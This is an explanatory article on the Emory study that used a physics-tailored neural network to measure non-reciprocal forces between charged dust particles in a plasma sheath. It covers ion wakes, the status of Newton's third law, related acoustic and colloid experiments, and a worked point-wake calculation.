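# Non-reciprocal forces between dust particles in the Emory neural network study

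## Charged dust in a plasma and the April 2026 reports

In a dusty plasma, a gas of free electrons and ions with tiny solid particles floating in it, two particles can exert unequal forces on each other. The upper particle can attract the lower one while the lower one repels the upper. In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2025) measured this imbalance at Emory University in Atlanta by training a small neural network on the tracked motion of 9 to 18 plastic particles.

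Physicists call a force between two particles non-reciprocal when the push of A on B is not equal and opposite to the push of B on A. Theorists had predicted such forces in dusty plasmas, and the paper presents its result as a confirmation. The "unexpected physics" in the title refers instead to how a particle's size affects its charge and the range of its force.

### A 2023 preprint in the 2026 news

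Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) first posted this work as a preprint on 8 October 2023, well before many readers came across it in April 2026. They posted the last revision on 9 April 2025, and PNAS (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) published the paper on 31 July 2025. The university's own article, Emory News' *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma*, came out the same month.

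Other websites then republished the Emory text. On 21 February 2026, SciTechDaily carried *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in the Fourth State of Matter* (Clark, 2026), a lightly reworded version by the original writer, Carol Clark. ScienceDaily reissued the text on 23 April 2026, two and a half years after the physicists first made the work public.

On 10 March 2026 the National Academy of Sciences (2026) named the paper the winner of the Cozzarelli Prize in physical and mathematical sciences. The prize goes to one paper a year in each of six broad fields, and the editors chose the 2025 winners from more than 3,600 articles. Emory announced the award on 12 May in Emory News' *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026).

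In the press text, Ilya Nemenman, one of the two senior authors, also says the model describes the forces with more than 99% accuracy. But that figure measures how well the model fits each particle's total horizontal acceleration, and the force from any one neighbour accounts for only part of that acceleration.

Four people wrote the paper. Wentao Yu, the first author, was a PhD student at Emory who ran the experiments with Justin Burton and wrote all the code for the model. *Inferring force laws from many-body systems in dusty plasma by machine learning* (Yu, 2024) describes the six years of doctoral work that led to the paper, beginning with building a system to track particles in three dimensions. Burton is an experimental physicist whose laboratory studies dusty plasmas. Nemenman is a theorist who mostly studies living systems, such as how cells move through the body. Eslam Abdelaleem,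 then also an Emory graduate student, reviewed the code, and all four worked on the machine-learning theory. Yu has since moved to the California Institute of Technology and Abdelaleem to Georgia Tech.

Burton and Nemenman are continuing the project with a larger team. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy gave them one of 278 first-phase awards in its Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science, according to Emory News' *Emory receives U.S. Genesis Mission award to speed discovery through AI* (2026). After working with 18 particles, Burton wants a tool that can handle anything from 2,000 particles in a laboratory to the plasma around a supernova.

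### What a dusty plasma is

A plasma is a gas in which some of the atoms have lost electrons, leaving negative electrons and positive ions that move freely. Their charges very nearly cancel. Stars and lightning bolts are plasmas. To make one at Emory, Yu and colleagues filled a chamber with argon at 0.5 to 1.5 pascals, about a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, and fed 2 to 7 watts of radio-frequency power to a metal disc 15 centimetres wide. They measured 20 to 60 trillion electrons per cubic metre, which means that only about one argon atom in several million had lost an electron.

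A dusty plasma also contains solid specks, usually about 10 nanometres to 10 micrometres in size, according to *Dusty plasmas* (Merlino, 2021). The Emory particles are plastic spheres 8 to 12.8 micrometres in diameter, around the top of that range. Dusty plasmas also occur in Saturn's rings, comet tails and the machines that make computer chips.

Physicists got their laboratory method from those chip-making machines, more or less by accident. Merlino and Goree (2004) recount in *Dusty Plasmas in the Laboratory, Industry, and Space* that in 1989 Gary Selwyn of IBM shone a laser into a plasma of the kind that etches silicon wafers, to measure the gases in it. Light scattered from clouds of floating particles swamped the measurement. The industry had assumed that most dust got onto its wafers when people handled them in air, but these particles were growing inside the machine. Plasma physicists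 had been wondering how to stop dust from falling to the bottom of a chamber, and they now saw that a radio-frequency plasma could hold it up.

### Why the dust becomes negative

A particle in a plasma collects both electrons and ions. In the Emory experiments, the electrons had a temperature of 1 to 2 electronvolts (one electronvolt is roughly 11,600 kelvin), while the ions were near 0.04 electronvolts. An argon ion is also about 73,000 times heavier than an electron. With both differences, a typical electron moves more than a thousand times faster than a typical ion. Electrons therefore hit an uncharged particle far more often than ions do, and its charge turns negative.

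As the particle becomes more negative, it repels more electrons and attracts more ions, until the two currents match and the charge stops growing. Yu and colleagues put the charge on their particles at about 10,000 times that of an electron. A sphere 10 micrometres across with that charge would sit about 3 volts below the surrounding plasma, enough to turn back most electrons with energies of an electronvolt or two.

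The charge on a dust particle can change, unlike that of an electron or an ion. It depends on the density and speed of the electrons and ions nearby, so a particle that drifts into a different part of the plasma will gain or lose charge. In the layer where the Emory particles float, a small difference in height is enough to change a particle's charge.

### How the dust floats

The metal disc at the bottom of the chamber is an electrode, and it collects electrons faster than ions for the same reason the dust does. In the Emory experiments it settled at between −5 and −15 volts. The plasma sheath is a layer just above the electrode, with a strong electric field that points down toward it. This field pushes positive charges down and negative charges up.

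A negatively charged particle can therefore float at the height where the upward electric force equals its weight:

qE = mg

Here q is the size of the particle's charge, E is the field strength, m is the particle's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A middle-sized Emory particle, 9.46 micrometres across, has a mass of 0.66 nanograms. If it carries 10,000 electron charges, a field of about 4 volts per millimetre will hold it up. The Emory particles floated about 4.2 millimetres above the electrode.

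The balance is stable because the field gets stronger closer to the electrode. A particle that sinks is pushed up harder, and one that rises is pushed less and falls back. *Determination of the levitation limits of dust particles within the sheath* (2011) describes a field that changes almost linearly with height in the middle of the sheath, though not at its upper and lower edges. The Emory particles bobbed about 25 times a second, and the vertical forces on them were about 100 times larger than the other forces in the system.

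Heavier particles float lower. Doubling a sphere's diameter makes it eight times heavier but increases its charge by a much smaller factor. The larger particle therefore has less charge per unit of mass and needs a stronger field to hold it up, and the field is stronger further down. Yu and colleagues deliberately mixed three sizes of particle. Including the space they bobbed through, the particles occupied a region about 10 millimetres wide in each horizontal direction and 1 millimetre deep. This region is nearly flat, but in many pairs one particle is still clearly higher than the other.

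The field that lifts the dust also drives positive ions down toward the electrode. Yu and colleagues give their speed past the particles as more than 2 kilometres per second, several times faster than the random motion of ions at that temperature. *Dust as probes* (2020), a study of dust floating in a glass box, describes how the negative particles deflect the passing ions, causing extra positive charge to build up just below each particle. This charge, called the ion wake, can pull on a second particle lower down.

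In Emory News, Nemenman says that "a leading particle attracts the trailing particle", while the trailing one always repels the leading one. These terms describe the particles' positions in the ion flow, so neither particle has to be moving. The leading particle is the upper one, which the ions reach first. In the paper, the attraction appears only when the vertical gap between the two particles is large enough, a condition his sentence leaves out.

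### Screening and gas drag

The dust particles are negatively charged, so without the plasma they would repel each other. The plasma weakens this repulsion through an effect called screening. Each particle repels nearby electrons and attracts positive ions, which leaves some extra positive charge around it. From a distance, this positive charge cancels part of the particle's negative charge.

The usual description of the result is a screened Coulomb force, also known as a Yukawa force. *A Simple Method to Measure the Interaction Potential of Dielectric Grains* (2010) treats it as the normal model for dust, while warning that results from one kind of plasma may not carry over to the sheath of another. The starting point is the energy of two charges at a distance r. *Interplay of single particle and collective response in molecular dynamics simulation* (2017) writes this as the ordinary electrical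 energy multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with distance. The force is the rate at which that energy falls as the particles move apart:

F = (A/r)(1/r + 1/λ)e^(−r/λ)

F is the strength of the repulsion and r is the distance between the particles. The screening length λ sets how quickly the force falls with distance, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. A sets the overall strength of the force. In theory, A equals the product of the two charges divided by 4πε₀, where ε₀ is the permittivity of free space, a constant that sets the strength of electric forces in a vacuum.

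When the particles are much closer together than λ, the formula reduces to A/r², which is Coulomb's inverse-square law. The force is 74% of what it would be without the plasma at a distance of one screening length, 20% at three, and 4% at five. It weakens gradually, with no sharp cutoff.

These forces are tiny. Even without screening, two particles with 10,000 electron charges each, half a millimetre apart, would repel each other with about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ newtons, around one-seventieth of the weight of the 9.46-micrometre particle. But gravity does not act sideways, so a force this weak can still strongly affect the dust's horizontal motion.

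Neutral argon atoms slow that motion by striking the particles, which creates a drag force proportional to each particle's speed. At a pressure of 1 pascal, this gas drag alone would slow a 10-micrometre particle by almost two-thirds in about 0.8 seconds.

The screened Coulomb formula always gives equal pushes on both particles, because A depends only on the product of their charges and so stays the same when the particles are swapped. It also never gives an attraction between two negative charges. Yu and colleagues therefore fit it only to pairs at the same height, where theory predicts equal and opposite forces.

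## What makes a force non-reciprocal

Under Newton's third law, two objects always push or pull on each other equally hard and in opposite directions. The screened Coulomb force follows this rule, but ion wakes add a force that can be much stronger on one dust particle than on the other. To define the difference exactly, let F_ij be the force on particle i due to particle j, and F_ji the force on j due to i. Each is a vector, with a direction as well as a strength. The force between the particles is non-reciprocal when

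F_ij ≠ −F_ji

The two forces may have different strengths, or they may not point in exactly opposite directions.

### Splitting the force in two

In a later study from Burton's laboratory, Shu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters*, split the force on particle i into two parts:

reciprocal part = ½(F_ij − F_ji)

non-reciprocal part = ½(F_ij + F_ji)

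The force on particle i, F_ij, is the sum of a reciprocal part and a non-reciprocal part. The force on j has the same non-reciprocal part, but its reciprocal part is reversed. The reciprocal part therefore pushes the two particles in opposite directions, while the non-reciprocal part pushes both the same way.

Suppose the upper particle is to the left of the lower one. Horizontally, the lower particle pushes the upper one to the left with 3 units of force, and the upper particle pushes the lower one to the right with 1 unit. The reciprocal part is then a repulsion of 2 units on each particle, and the non-reciprocal part is a push of 1 unit to the left on each.

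Ivlev, Bartnick and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Mechanics where Newton’s Third Law is Broken*, measure the imbalance by the ratio Δ of the non-reciprocal part to the reciprocal part. Δ is 0 when the forces obey Newton's third law and ½ in the example above. If Δ is greater than 1, both forces point the same way, so one particle moves toward its neighbour while the neighbour moves away. The leading and trailing particles Nemenman describes are an example.

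The split also separates two kinds of motion. Adding the forces on both particles gives the acceleration of their centre of mass:

MA = F_ij + F_ji = 2N

M is the total mass of the pair, A is the acceleration of its centre of mass, and N is the non-reciprocal part of the force. The reciprocal part cancels out, so it can push the particles apart or pull them together, but only the non-reciprocal part can accelerate their centre of mass. If the particles have equal masses, the non-reciprocal part accelerates both equally and does not affect the distance between them.

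### Where the missing momentum goes

The total momentum of a closed system (the sum of mass times velocity for everything in it) stays constant. *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026), a review of the field, describes Newton's third law as formally equivalent to this rule. The pair in the example above seems to break the rule by gaining momentum to the left.

But two dust particles in a plasma are not a closed system, because ions constantly stream past them. A negative particle pulls on a passing ion and bends its path, and the ion pulls back equally hard, as Newton's third law requires. When one dust particle is lower than the other and off to one side, the ions carry away some net sideways momentum. In the example, they carry momentum to the right as fast as the pair gains it to the left, and they later pass it on to gas atoms or the electrode.

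The electric field in the sheath accelerates new ions downward to replace those that have left, and the radio-frequency supply maintains the field. The unequal forces can therefore last as long as the power is on.

The forces between dust particles can be non-reciprocal only if the plasma around them is driven, for instance by a field that makes it flow. Ivlev and colleagues point out that effective forces remain reciprocal when the medium between the particles is in equilibrium. In a uniform medium at equilibrium, the forces come from an energy that depends only on the particles' relative positions. Moving both particles together leaves this energy unchanged, so there is no net force on the pair. Screening alone therefore cannot make the forces unequal.

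The same accounting applies beyond dust. According to *Nonreciprocal many-body physics*, moving electric charges exchange momentum with the electromagnetic field they generate, and swimming embryos exchange it with the fluid around them. The review compares this to what happens to energy when a non-conservative force acts. With friction, for example, a sliding block's kinetic energy turns into heat in the block and the floor.

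### Whether the dust breaks Newton's law

Newton's third law still holds for non-reciprocal forces once the surrounding water or plasma is included. Similarly, when a car pulls away from a traffic light, the road and the Earth take up the opposite momentum. Press reports often describe non-reciprocal forces as a violation of the law, which is arguably a misnomer. A recent example is Lee (2026), *Physicists Made 10,000 Particles Defy Newton’s Third Law for an Hour*, about an experiment with particles in water.

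Physicists tend to word this a little more carefully. Shu and colleagues write that the forces "effectively" violate the third law, and Ivlev and colleagues, despite their paper's title, state that the law holds for the particles and their environment together.

It still makes sense to call the forces unequal. The Emory physicists tracked only the dust, and equations of motion for the dust alone contain unequal forces. Equal and opposite forces of any strength would give the wrong answer, because they cannot accelerate a pair's centre of mass as unequal forces can. Gas drag and the confining electric fields can also accelerate it, but they do not depend on the distance between the two particles. The non-reciprocal part of the force does, so experimenters can measure its effect separately.

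The effective force between dust particles is therefore non-reciprocal, but saying that it breaks Newton's third law is accurate only with the caveat that the plasma has been left out.

### Equal forces, unequal accelerations

Two particles can accelerate unequally even when the forces between them are reciprocal. For example, two of the Emory particles at the same height, one 12.8 micrometres across and the other 8 micrometres, repel each other horizontally with equal force. The larger one is about four times heavier, so the smaller one accelerates about four times as much.

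The Emory network learns the reduced force, which is the force divided by the mass of the particle it acts on. Two reduced forces can therefore differ even when the forces themselves are equal. In one pair that Yu and colleagues examined, the reduced forces differed by a factor of 2.6, which they identify as the ratio of the masses.

### Unequal charges and lost or gained energy

Unequal charges do not make a force non-reciprocal either. In the sheath, a particle usually becomes more negative as it moves down, so the lower of two identical particles carries more charge. The direct repulsion between them, leaving out the wakes, depends on the charges only through their product, so the forces on the two particles are still equal and opposite.

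What the changing charge does affect is energy. A force is conservative if it does no net work on a particle that makes a round trip back to its starting point. To see why the repulsion here is not conservative, hold one particle still and take the other on the following trip:

1. Push it toward the fixed particle along a slightly higher path, where its charge is smaller.
2. Lower it a little, so that it gains charge.
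3. Let the repulsion push it back out along the lower path.
4. Raise it to its starting point, far enough away that the repulsion is negligible.

If the charge is 10% larger on the way out, the repulsion gives back about 10% more energy than the inward push used up. Gravity and the lift from the sheath do no net work over the whole trip, because each depends only on height. The extra energy comes from the plasma, which recharges the particle as it moves. If the particle went around the loop the other way, it would lose kinetic energy.

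A force can therefore be reciprocal without being conservative. A non-reciprocal force can also be conservative, at least in a limited sense. Ivlev and colleagues showed that if Δ is the same at every distance, a change of variables makes the unequal forces equal. It divides the mass of the particle under the stronger force by 1 + Δ and the mass of the other by 1 − Δ. In the 3-to-1 example, where Δ is ½, the upper particle's mass becomes two-thirds of its real value and the lower particle's mass doubles. The equations of motion then contain a force of 2 units on each particle, and a modified momentum and a modified energy both stay constant.

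These differ from the dust's real momentum and energy, which can still change. The method also fails for wakes, because their Δ varies with distance. Particles that interact through wake forces can keep gaining energy from the plasma until gas drag balances the gain.

### Different heights and equal heights

The wakes make the horizontal forces unequal when the particles are at different heights. The lower particle is closer to the upper one's wake than the upper particle is to the lower one's wake. As Ivlev and colleagues explain, the direct repulsion is the same on both particles but the pull from the wakes is not. The stronger pull on the lower particle cancels more of the repulsion on it, or even outweighs it, so the net repulsion on the upper particle is larger. In terms of the split, the wakes add a push on both particles, directed from the lower one toward the upper one.

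Yu et al. and Ivlev et al. both describe the interaction between particles at the same height as reciprocal. This is correct for the horizontal forces, which are the only ones the Emory network learns. If the particles and their wakes are identical, each particle is the same distance from its neighbour's wake, so the horizontal pulls are equal and opposite.

The full forces, however, do not cancel. Each particle's wake is below and to the side of its neighbour, so it pulls the neighbour down. Adding F_ij and F_ji therefore leaves a net downward force, so the interaction is non-reciprocal by the exact definition even here. In simulations of three particles, Shu and colleagues found that this net force was mostly downward, grew as the particles moved closer, and approached zero when they were far apart.

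The downward pull, which a horizontal measurement would not detect, is smaller than the horizontal repulsion but not negligible. Shu and colleagues modelled each wake as a positive charge 0.3 screening lengths below its particle, with a screening length of 0.45 millimetres. If the wake's charge is 0.4 times the particle's own, one of the values they used, then two particles half a millimetre apart are each pulled down with about 15% of the force that pushes them apart.

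### Sound waves and electric fields in water

Two experiments published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026 produced non-reciprocal forces in very different media. Both required particles of different sizes.

In *Nonreciprocal wave-mediated interactions power a classical time crystal*, Morrell, Elliott and Grier (2025) levitated millimetre-sized polystyrene beads in air with a standing sound wave, which could hold them at points 4.3 millimetres apart. Each bead scatters some of the sound, and the scattered waves push on its neighbour. Some of these waves leave the pair and carry momentum away, much as the ions do in a plasma.

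In the formula that Morrell and colleagues derived for beads of the same material, the non-reciprocal part of the force is proportional to the difference between the squares of the two radii, so identical beads push on each other equally. A pair of suitably unequal beads can take enough energy from the sound wave to keep oscillating despite air drag, without a push timed to its motion. Physicists call this repeating motion a time crystal. Physics World's *Time crystal emerges in acoustic tweezers* (2026) reported that the interactions "appear to violate" Newton's third law.

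The particles in Lee's headline were colloids, tiny particles suspended in a liquid. In *Arrested coarsening in active colloidal suspensions driven by nonreciprocal electrohydrodynamic interactions*, Hara, Okada and colleagues (2025) put polystyrene spheres with radii of 1 and 1.5 micrometres in water and applied an electric field that alternated 1,000 times a second. The field made water flow around each sphere, and these flows drew the spheres together. The strength of the flow depends on the square of the field, so the flow does not reverse when the field does. The strength also rises with roughly the fourth power of the radius, so the larger sphere's flow is about five times stronger. The larger sphere therefore attracts the smaller one more than the smaller one attracts it.

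Neither a large nor a small sphere could propel itself alone, but when the two met, they moved off together with the large one in front. Their average speed was 0.51 micrometres per second, or about one large-sphere diameter every six seconds. Hara and colleagues took this motion as direct evidence of non-reciprocal forces, since reciprocal ones cannot move an isolated pair's centre of mass. The lower dust particle can similarly follow the upper one.

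*Tiny Particles Defy Action-Reaction Symmetry to Stay in Motion* (Tokyo University of Science, 2026) describes the behavior of more than 10,000 spheres over more than an hour. Spheres of a single size settled into motionless crystals, but a mixture of sizes formed clusters that kept breaking up and re-forming. Unequal forces only partly explain this behavior. When Hara and colleagues simulated a mixture in which the smaller spheres had the stronger pull, pairs still propelled themselves, but few small clusters broke away.

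Unlike in the other two systems, two identical dust particles can exert unequal forces on each other. The ions all stream in one direction, so a difference in height between the particles is enough to make the forces unequal.

### The two boats

In Emory News, the university's press office explains non-reciprocal forces by comparing the dust particles to two boats crossing a lake. Each boat's wake attracts or repels the other boat, depending on whether they travel side by side or one behind the other. The comparison correctly suggests that the force passes through the surrounding medium and depends on how the pair is arranged. Boats side by side correspond to particles at the same height, and boats in a line to particles at different heights.

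But the comparison leaves out the main point, that the forces on the two boats can be unequal. The dust floats while the ions move past it, but the comparison suggests that the dust travels through a still medium under its own power. An ion wake is also a region of charge, rather than a series of waves like a boat's wake.

Morrell uses a similar image for the beads held up by sound. In SciTechDaily, she describes two ferries of different sizes that push each other around with their waves "to different degrees". The forces in this image are unequal because the ferries differ in size, which explains the beads but not two identical dust particles.

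Two boats moored in a river, one upstream of the other and slightly to the side, would be a closer match for the dust. The current supplies the energy, and the downstream boat sits in water the upstream boat has disturbed, while the upstream boat sits in much calmer water. Yu and colleagues similarly describe the ions as a fast-flowing "river".

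## How the ion wake makes the pair force one-sided

The pair force is the effective force on one dust particle due to another. In the plasma sheath, it comes from the other particle's negative charge and from the positively charged ion wake below that particle. The "river" of ions that Yu and colleagues describe flows downward, so each particle has a wake only below it. The horizontal forces on two particles at different heights are therefore unequal.

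### How ions gather below a particle

The ions are already moving fast when they reach the dust. Under the Bohm criterion, a standard result in plasma physics, ions must enter a sheath at least as fast as the ion sound speed. This is the speed of pressure waves in the plasma, in which the electrons provide the pressure and the ions nearly all of the mass:

c_s = √(k_B T_e/m_i)

T_e is the electron temperature, m_i is the ion mass, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. For argon at Emory's electron temperatures of 1 to 2 electronvolts, the sound speed c_s is between 1.6 and 2.2 kilometres per second. The Emory ions move at more than 2 kilometres per second, so they pass the dust at about the sound speed or faster. Physicists usually express this speed as a Mach number M, the ion speed divided by c_s.

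The criterion follows from the fact that a sheath contains more ions than electrons. Ions speed up as they fall into the sheath, which spreads them out. If they entered slowly, their density would drop faster than the electrons' density, and the sheath would be negative instead of positive.

A negative particle pulls passing ions inward, and *Plasma flow around and charge distribution of a dust cluster* (2018) compares it to a lens. The following distances are rough estimates for ions falling at 2 kilometres per second past a particle with 10,000 electron charges, and they ignore screening and any further acceleration in the sheath. An ion whose original path would have missed the particle's centre by 0.05 millimetres crosses the vertical line through the particle 0.14 millimetres below it. An ion that would have missed by 0.1 millimetres crosses the line 0.58 millimetres below.

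The particle bends the paths of the positive ions but does not focus them at a single point, so they gather in a long cloud with extra positive charge. The particle also absorbs some of the ions that hit it, which leaves a gap in the flow just behind it. Ludwig, Miloch and colleagues (2012), in *On the Wake Structure in Streaming Complex Plasmas*, name this absorption and the bending of ion paths as the two main causes of the wake's shape. Both effects are stronger when the ions are cold and when the flow is faster than sound.

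Each ion passes through the wake quickly. At 2 kilometres per second, it travels a millimetre in half a microsecond, and other ions take its place. If the dust particle moves, the next ions bend toward its new position. In *Dust charging in dynamic ion wakes*, Matthews, Sanford and colleagues (2019) report that ions take about a microsecond to settle into a new pattern. A dust particle moving at 20 millimetres per second travels only 0.02 micrometres in that time, so the wake effectively moves with it.

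The wake also lies almost directly below its particle. A magnet inside the Emory electrode makes the ions swirl as they fall, but they move downward orders of magnitude faster than sideways, according to Shu and colleagues.

### Why there is no wake above

In a plasma at rest, ions drift in from every direction and form an even cloud around a negative particle. This cloud does much of the screening. Hamaguchi and Farouki (1994), in *Plasma-particulate interactions in nonuniform plasmas with finite flows*, found that ions do not contribute to the cloud when they flow much faster than their random motion, so only the electrons screen the particle. Yu and colleagues estimate that electrons alone would give a screening length of 1 to 2 millimetres in their experiments.

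A fast ion's path starts to bend toward the particle as it approaches, but the ion goes by before it can shift far sideways. Most of the shift happens afterward, as the sideways speed it has gained carries it in beneath the particle.

The disturbance cannot easily travel back up, either. In *Interaction between dust grains near a conducting wall*, Ignatov derived the electric potential (energy per unit charge) around a particle in a stream of ions that all move down at the same speed. The potential is the sum of a screened repulsion, which is the same above and below the particle, and the wake. The wake is exactly zero everywhere above the particle because no ion in the model moves upward to carry the disturbance there.

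Real ions also have random motion, so the wake should disappear if they flow slowly enough. Hutchinson (2012), in *Intergrain forces in low Mach-number plasma wakes*, looked for the speed at which this happens, using simulations that followed individual ions. When the electrons were 100 times hotter than the ions, the positive region below a particle almost disappeared at about Mach 0.3. When they were 10 times hotter, it disappeared at about Mach 0.5. In the Emory study, the electrons are tens of times hotter than the ions and the ions flow at about Mach 1, so a wake should form.

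### The theory of the 1990s

In the early 1990s, experimenters found that dust in a plasma sheath could arrange itself into crystals. Theorists wanted to know how negatively charged particles could attract each other at all. Vladimirov and Nambu, in *Collective mechanism for attraction of charged particulates in plasmas with finite flows*, gave a short account of an answer they published in 1995. They considered a stationary particle in ions flowing faster than sound, and split the potential around it into the usual screened repulsion and an extra part due to waves in the flow. Directly in line with the flow, they found that this extra part is approximately

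Φ = (2Q/|z|) cos(|z|/L)/(1 − 1/M²), with L = λ_e √(M² − 1)

Q is the particle's charge, |z| is the distance from it along the flow, and λ_e is the screening length due to electrons alone. The units are chosen so that a bare charge has a potential of Q/|z|. Where the cosine is negative, Φ has the opposite sign to the particle's own potential, so it attracts a second particle of the same charge.

If λ_e is 1 millimetre and the ions flow at Mach 1.5, L is 1.1 millimetres and the first region of attraction runs from about 1.8 to 5.3 millimetres. But the formula is valid only at distances greater than L, and it gives an infinite potential at exactly Mach 1. It is therefore of little use for two Emory particles whose heights differ by a few tenths of a millimetre.

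Vladimirov and Nambu compared the effect to the pairing of electrons in a superconductor, where two negative charges also attract each other through a disturbance in the material around them. They were mainly interested in the attraction rather than any imbalance in the forces. The formula depends only on the size of z, so on its own it does not distinguish above from below.

Ishihara and Vladimirov (1997), in *Wake potential of a dust grain in a plasma with ion flow*, described the geometry more fully. When the particle and the ions move past each other faster than sound, the wake fills a cone behind the particle, like the cone of sound behind a supersonic aircraft. Inside the cone the potential rises and falls regularly, with minima several screening lengths apart. They suggested that this pattern might help explain the spacing of the crystals.

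The ripples arise because the ions overshoot. The particle pulls them inward, and they crowd together, spread out and repeat the cycle as the flow carries them down. Hutchinson gives the length of one cycle as 2πλ_e M, which at Emory would be at least 6 millimetres, longer than the gap between the dust and the electrode. The formula assumes a uniform plasma, and a sheath is not uniform, but it suggests that only the first positive region matters for the Emory particles.

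### Replacing the wake with a point charge

Simulating the ions themselves takes a lot of computing. Hutchinson used about 100 million ions to find the force on a single stationary particle, and every 1,000 time steps took about an hour on 128 processors. A simulation of moving dust needs the force on every particle at thousands of moments. Physicists therefore often replace the wake with one positive point charge at a fixed distance below its particle.

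*Effect of strong wakes on waves in two-dimensional plasma crystals* (2013) calls this the "Yukawa/point-wake model". The force on particle i due to particle j is the repulsion from j plus the attraction to j's wake, and both follow the screened Coulomb formula. To write this down, let f(d) be the strength of the screened force at a distance d, leaving out the charges:

f(d) = (1/d)(1/d + 1/λ)e^(−d/λ)

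The horizontal force on i is then

F_ij = A[(ρ/r) f(r) − w(ρ/s) f(s)]

A positive value is a repulsion. A is the product of the two charges divided by 4πε₀, as before, and w is the wake charge fraction, the positive charge of the wake divided by the size of the particle's own charge. The horizontal distance between the particles is ρ. The fractions ρ/r and ρ/s pick out the horizontal part of each force. The other two distances are

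r = √(ρ² + (z_i − z_j)²), from i to j

s = √(ρ² + (z_i − z_j + h)²), from i to j's wake

Here z_i and z_j are the heights of the particles, and h is the distance from each particle down to its wake.

Swapping i and j gives the force on the other particle. The height difference z_i − z_j changes sign, but r stays the same because the difference is squared. But s changes, because h is added before the squaring and always has the same sign. The two particles are then at different distances from each other's wakes, so the horizontal forces on them are unequal.

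The horizontal forces would be equal if w were zero (no wake), if h were zero (the wake sits on the particle and just cancels part of its charge), or if the particles were at the same height. A second, identical wake above each particle would also make them equal. According to *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* (2026), this may happen in PK-4, a dusty plasma experiment on the International Space Station. Its electric field can reverse direction rapidly, so wakes form on both sides of each particle, and the forces along the field should be reciprocal.

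Unequal charges do not matter as long as w and h are the same for both particles, because each wake's charge is proportional to its particle's charge. Both terms then contain the same product of charges.

The model includes the pull of particle j's wake on particle i but no matching pull on j, because the ions carry away the momentum that i gives the wake. If a rigid rod held the wake's positive charge below j, the rod would pass i's pull on the charge to j, and the total forces on i and j would be equal and opposite.

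The wake is directly below its particle, so its horizontal pull on the other particle acts along the same line as the direct repulsion. Yu and colleagues could therefore give each horizontal pair force as a single positive or negative number, with no perpendicular component.

### How good the simplification is

The model assumes that each wake is the same whether or not another particle is nearby. Hutchinson tested this by placing a second particle one electron screening length downstream of the first and half a screening length to the side. He compared the sideways force on it with the force expected from the first particle's wake alone. For a small charge, the forces agreed very well at subsonic flow speeds, and earlier simulations had found fairly good agreement at the sound speed. For a charge ten times larger, the agreement was worse, particularly near Mach 0.4.

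Hutchinson expressed charge relative to the electron temperature and screening length. The two cases had relative charges of 0.02 and 0.2, and the value for an Emory particle with 10,000 electron charges is roughly 0.01. The assumption should therefore be reasonable for the force at Emory, though a nearby wake can also change the lower particle's charge.

Treating the whole wake as a single point charge is a cruder approximation. *Nonlinear regime of the mode-coupling instability in 2D plasma crystals* (2014) describes it as the most common way to represent a wake, but notes that calculations of the plasma's full response, like those of Ludwig and colleagues, agree better with experiments. The paper's simulations with a point-like wake could not reproduce an effect seen in a plasma crystal. Matthews and colleagues add that the model often works only when the wake's position and charge stay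 roughly constant.

Modeling the wake as a point charge has had successes, however. *Wake-mediated propulsion of an upstream particle in two-dimensional plasma crystals* (2017) used this model to reproduce an odd experimental result, in which an extra particle above a flat crystal travels along the channel between two rows of particles. The extra particle's wake attracts the crystal particles on either side and deforms the channel, which then pushes the extra particle forward. The model let researchers follow each of these steps.

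### A worked example

The calculation below uses values from simulations by Shu and colleagues: a screening length of 0.45 millimetres, a wake 0.135 millimetres below each particle and a wake charge fraction of 0.4. The two particles have equal charges and are 0.3 millimetres apart horizontally. The values are illustrative and were not fitted to the Emory network's output.

Distances are in millimetres and A is set to 1, so one unit of force is the force the two particles would exert on each other 1 millimetre apart with no plasma between them. For two particles with 10,000 electron charges each, that is about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ newtons.

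Suppose first that one particle is 0.15 millimetres higher than the other.

1. **Direct repulsion.** The distance between the particles is √(0.3² + 0.15²) = 0.335. The strength of the force is f(0.335) = 2.98 × (2.98 + 2.22) × 0.475 = 7.36. The horizontal part is 0.3/0.335 of this, or 6.59, and it is the same on both particles.
2. **Pull on the lower particle.** The upper particle's wake is 0.135 below it, which is only 0.015 above the lower particle. The distance to it is √(0.3² + 0.015²) = 0.300, and f(0.300) is 9.48. Nearly all of this force is horizontal, and multiplying by 0.4 gives a pull of 3.79.
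3. **Pull on the upper particle.** The lower particle's wake is 0.15 + 0.135 = 0.285 below the upper particle. The distance is √(0.3² + 0.285²) = 0.414, and f(0.414) is 4.47. The horizontal part is 3.24, and multiplying by 0.4 gives a pull of 1.30.
4. **Net forces.** The lower particle feels a repulsion of 6.59 − 3.79 = 2.80, and the upper one a repulsion of 6.59 − 1.30 = 5.29.

The upper particle is therefore pushed away 1.9 times as hard as the lower one. The reciprocal part of the force is a repulsion of 4.0 units on each particle, and the non-reciprocal part pushes both particles with 1.2 units in the direction from the lower one to the upper one.

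This is a large effect for such small objects. If both are 9.46-micrometre particles with 10,000 electron charges, the total force on the pair would accelerate its centre of mass sideways at about 44 millimetres per second squared. The Emory dust occupies a region only 10 millimetres wide.

The same steps give the horizontal forces at other height differences. The table shows them in the same units, rounded after the subtraction:

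| Height difference (mm) | Direct repulsion on each | Wake's pull on lower | Net force on lower | Wake's pull on upper | Net force on upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.51 | 2.81 | 6.70 | 2.81 | 6.70 |
| 0.15 | 6.59 | 3.79 | 2.80 | 1.30 | 5.29 |
| 0.30 | 2.97 | 2.46 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 2.43 |

When the height difference doubles from 0.15 to 0.30 millimetres, the horizontal repulsion falls by more than half, because the particles are further apart and more of the force between them is vertical. The wake's pull on the lower particle falls by only about a third, because that particle is still close to the wake. The repulsion and the pull nearly cancel, leaving a net repulsion of 0.51.

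A slightly stronger wake, with a charge fraction of 0.5, raises the pull on the lower particle to 3.08 and turns the net force on it into an attraction of 0.10. The force on the upper particle is still a repulsion of 2.29, so the pair now behaves as Nemenman describes. At this spacing, the net force on the lower particle changes from repulsion to attraction at a fraction of about 0.48.

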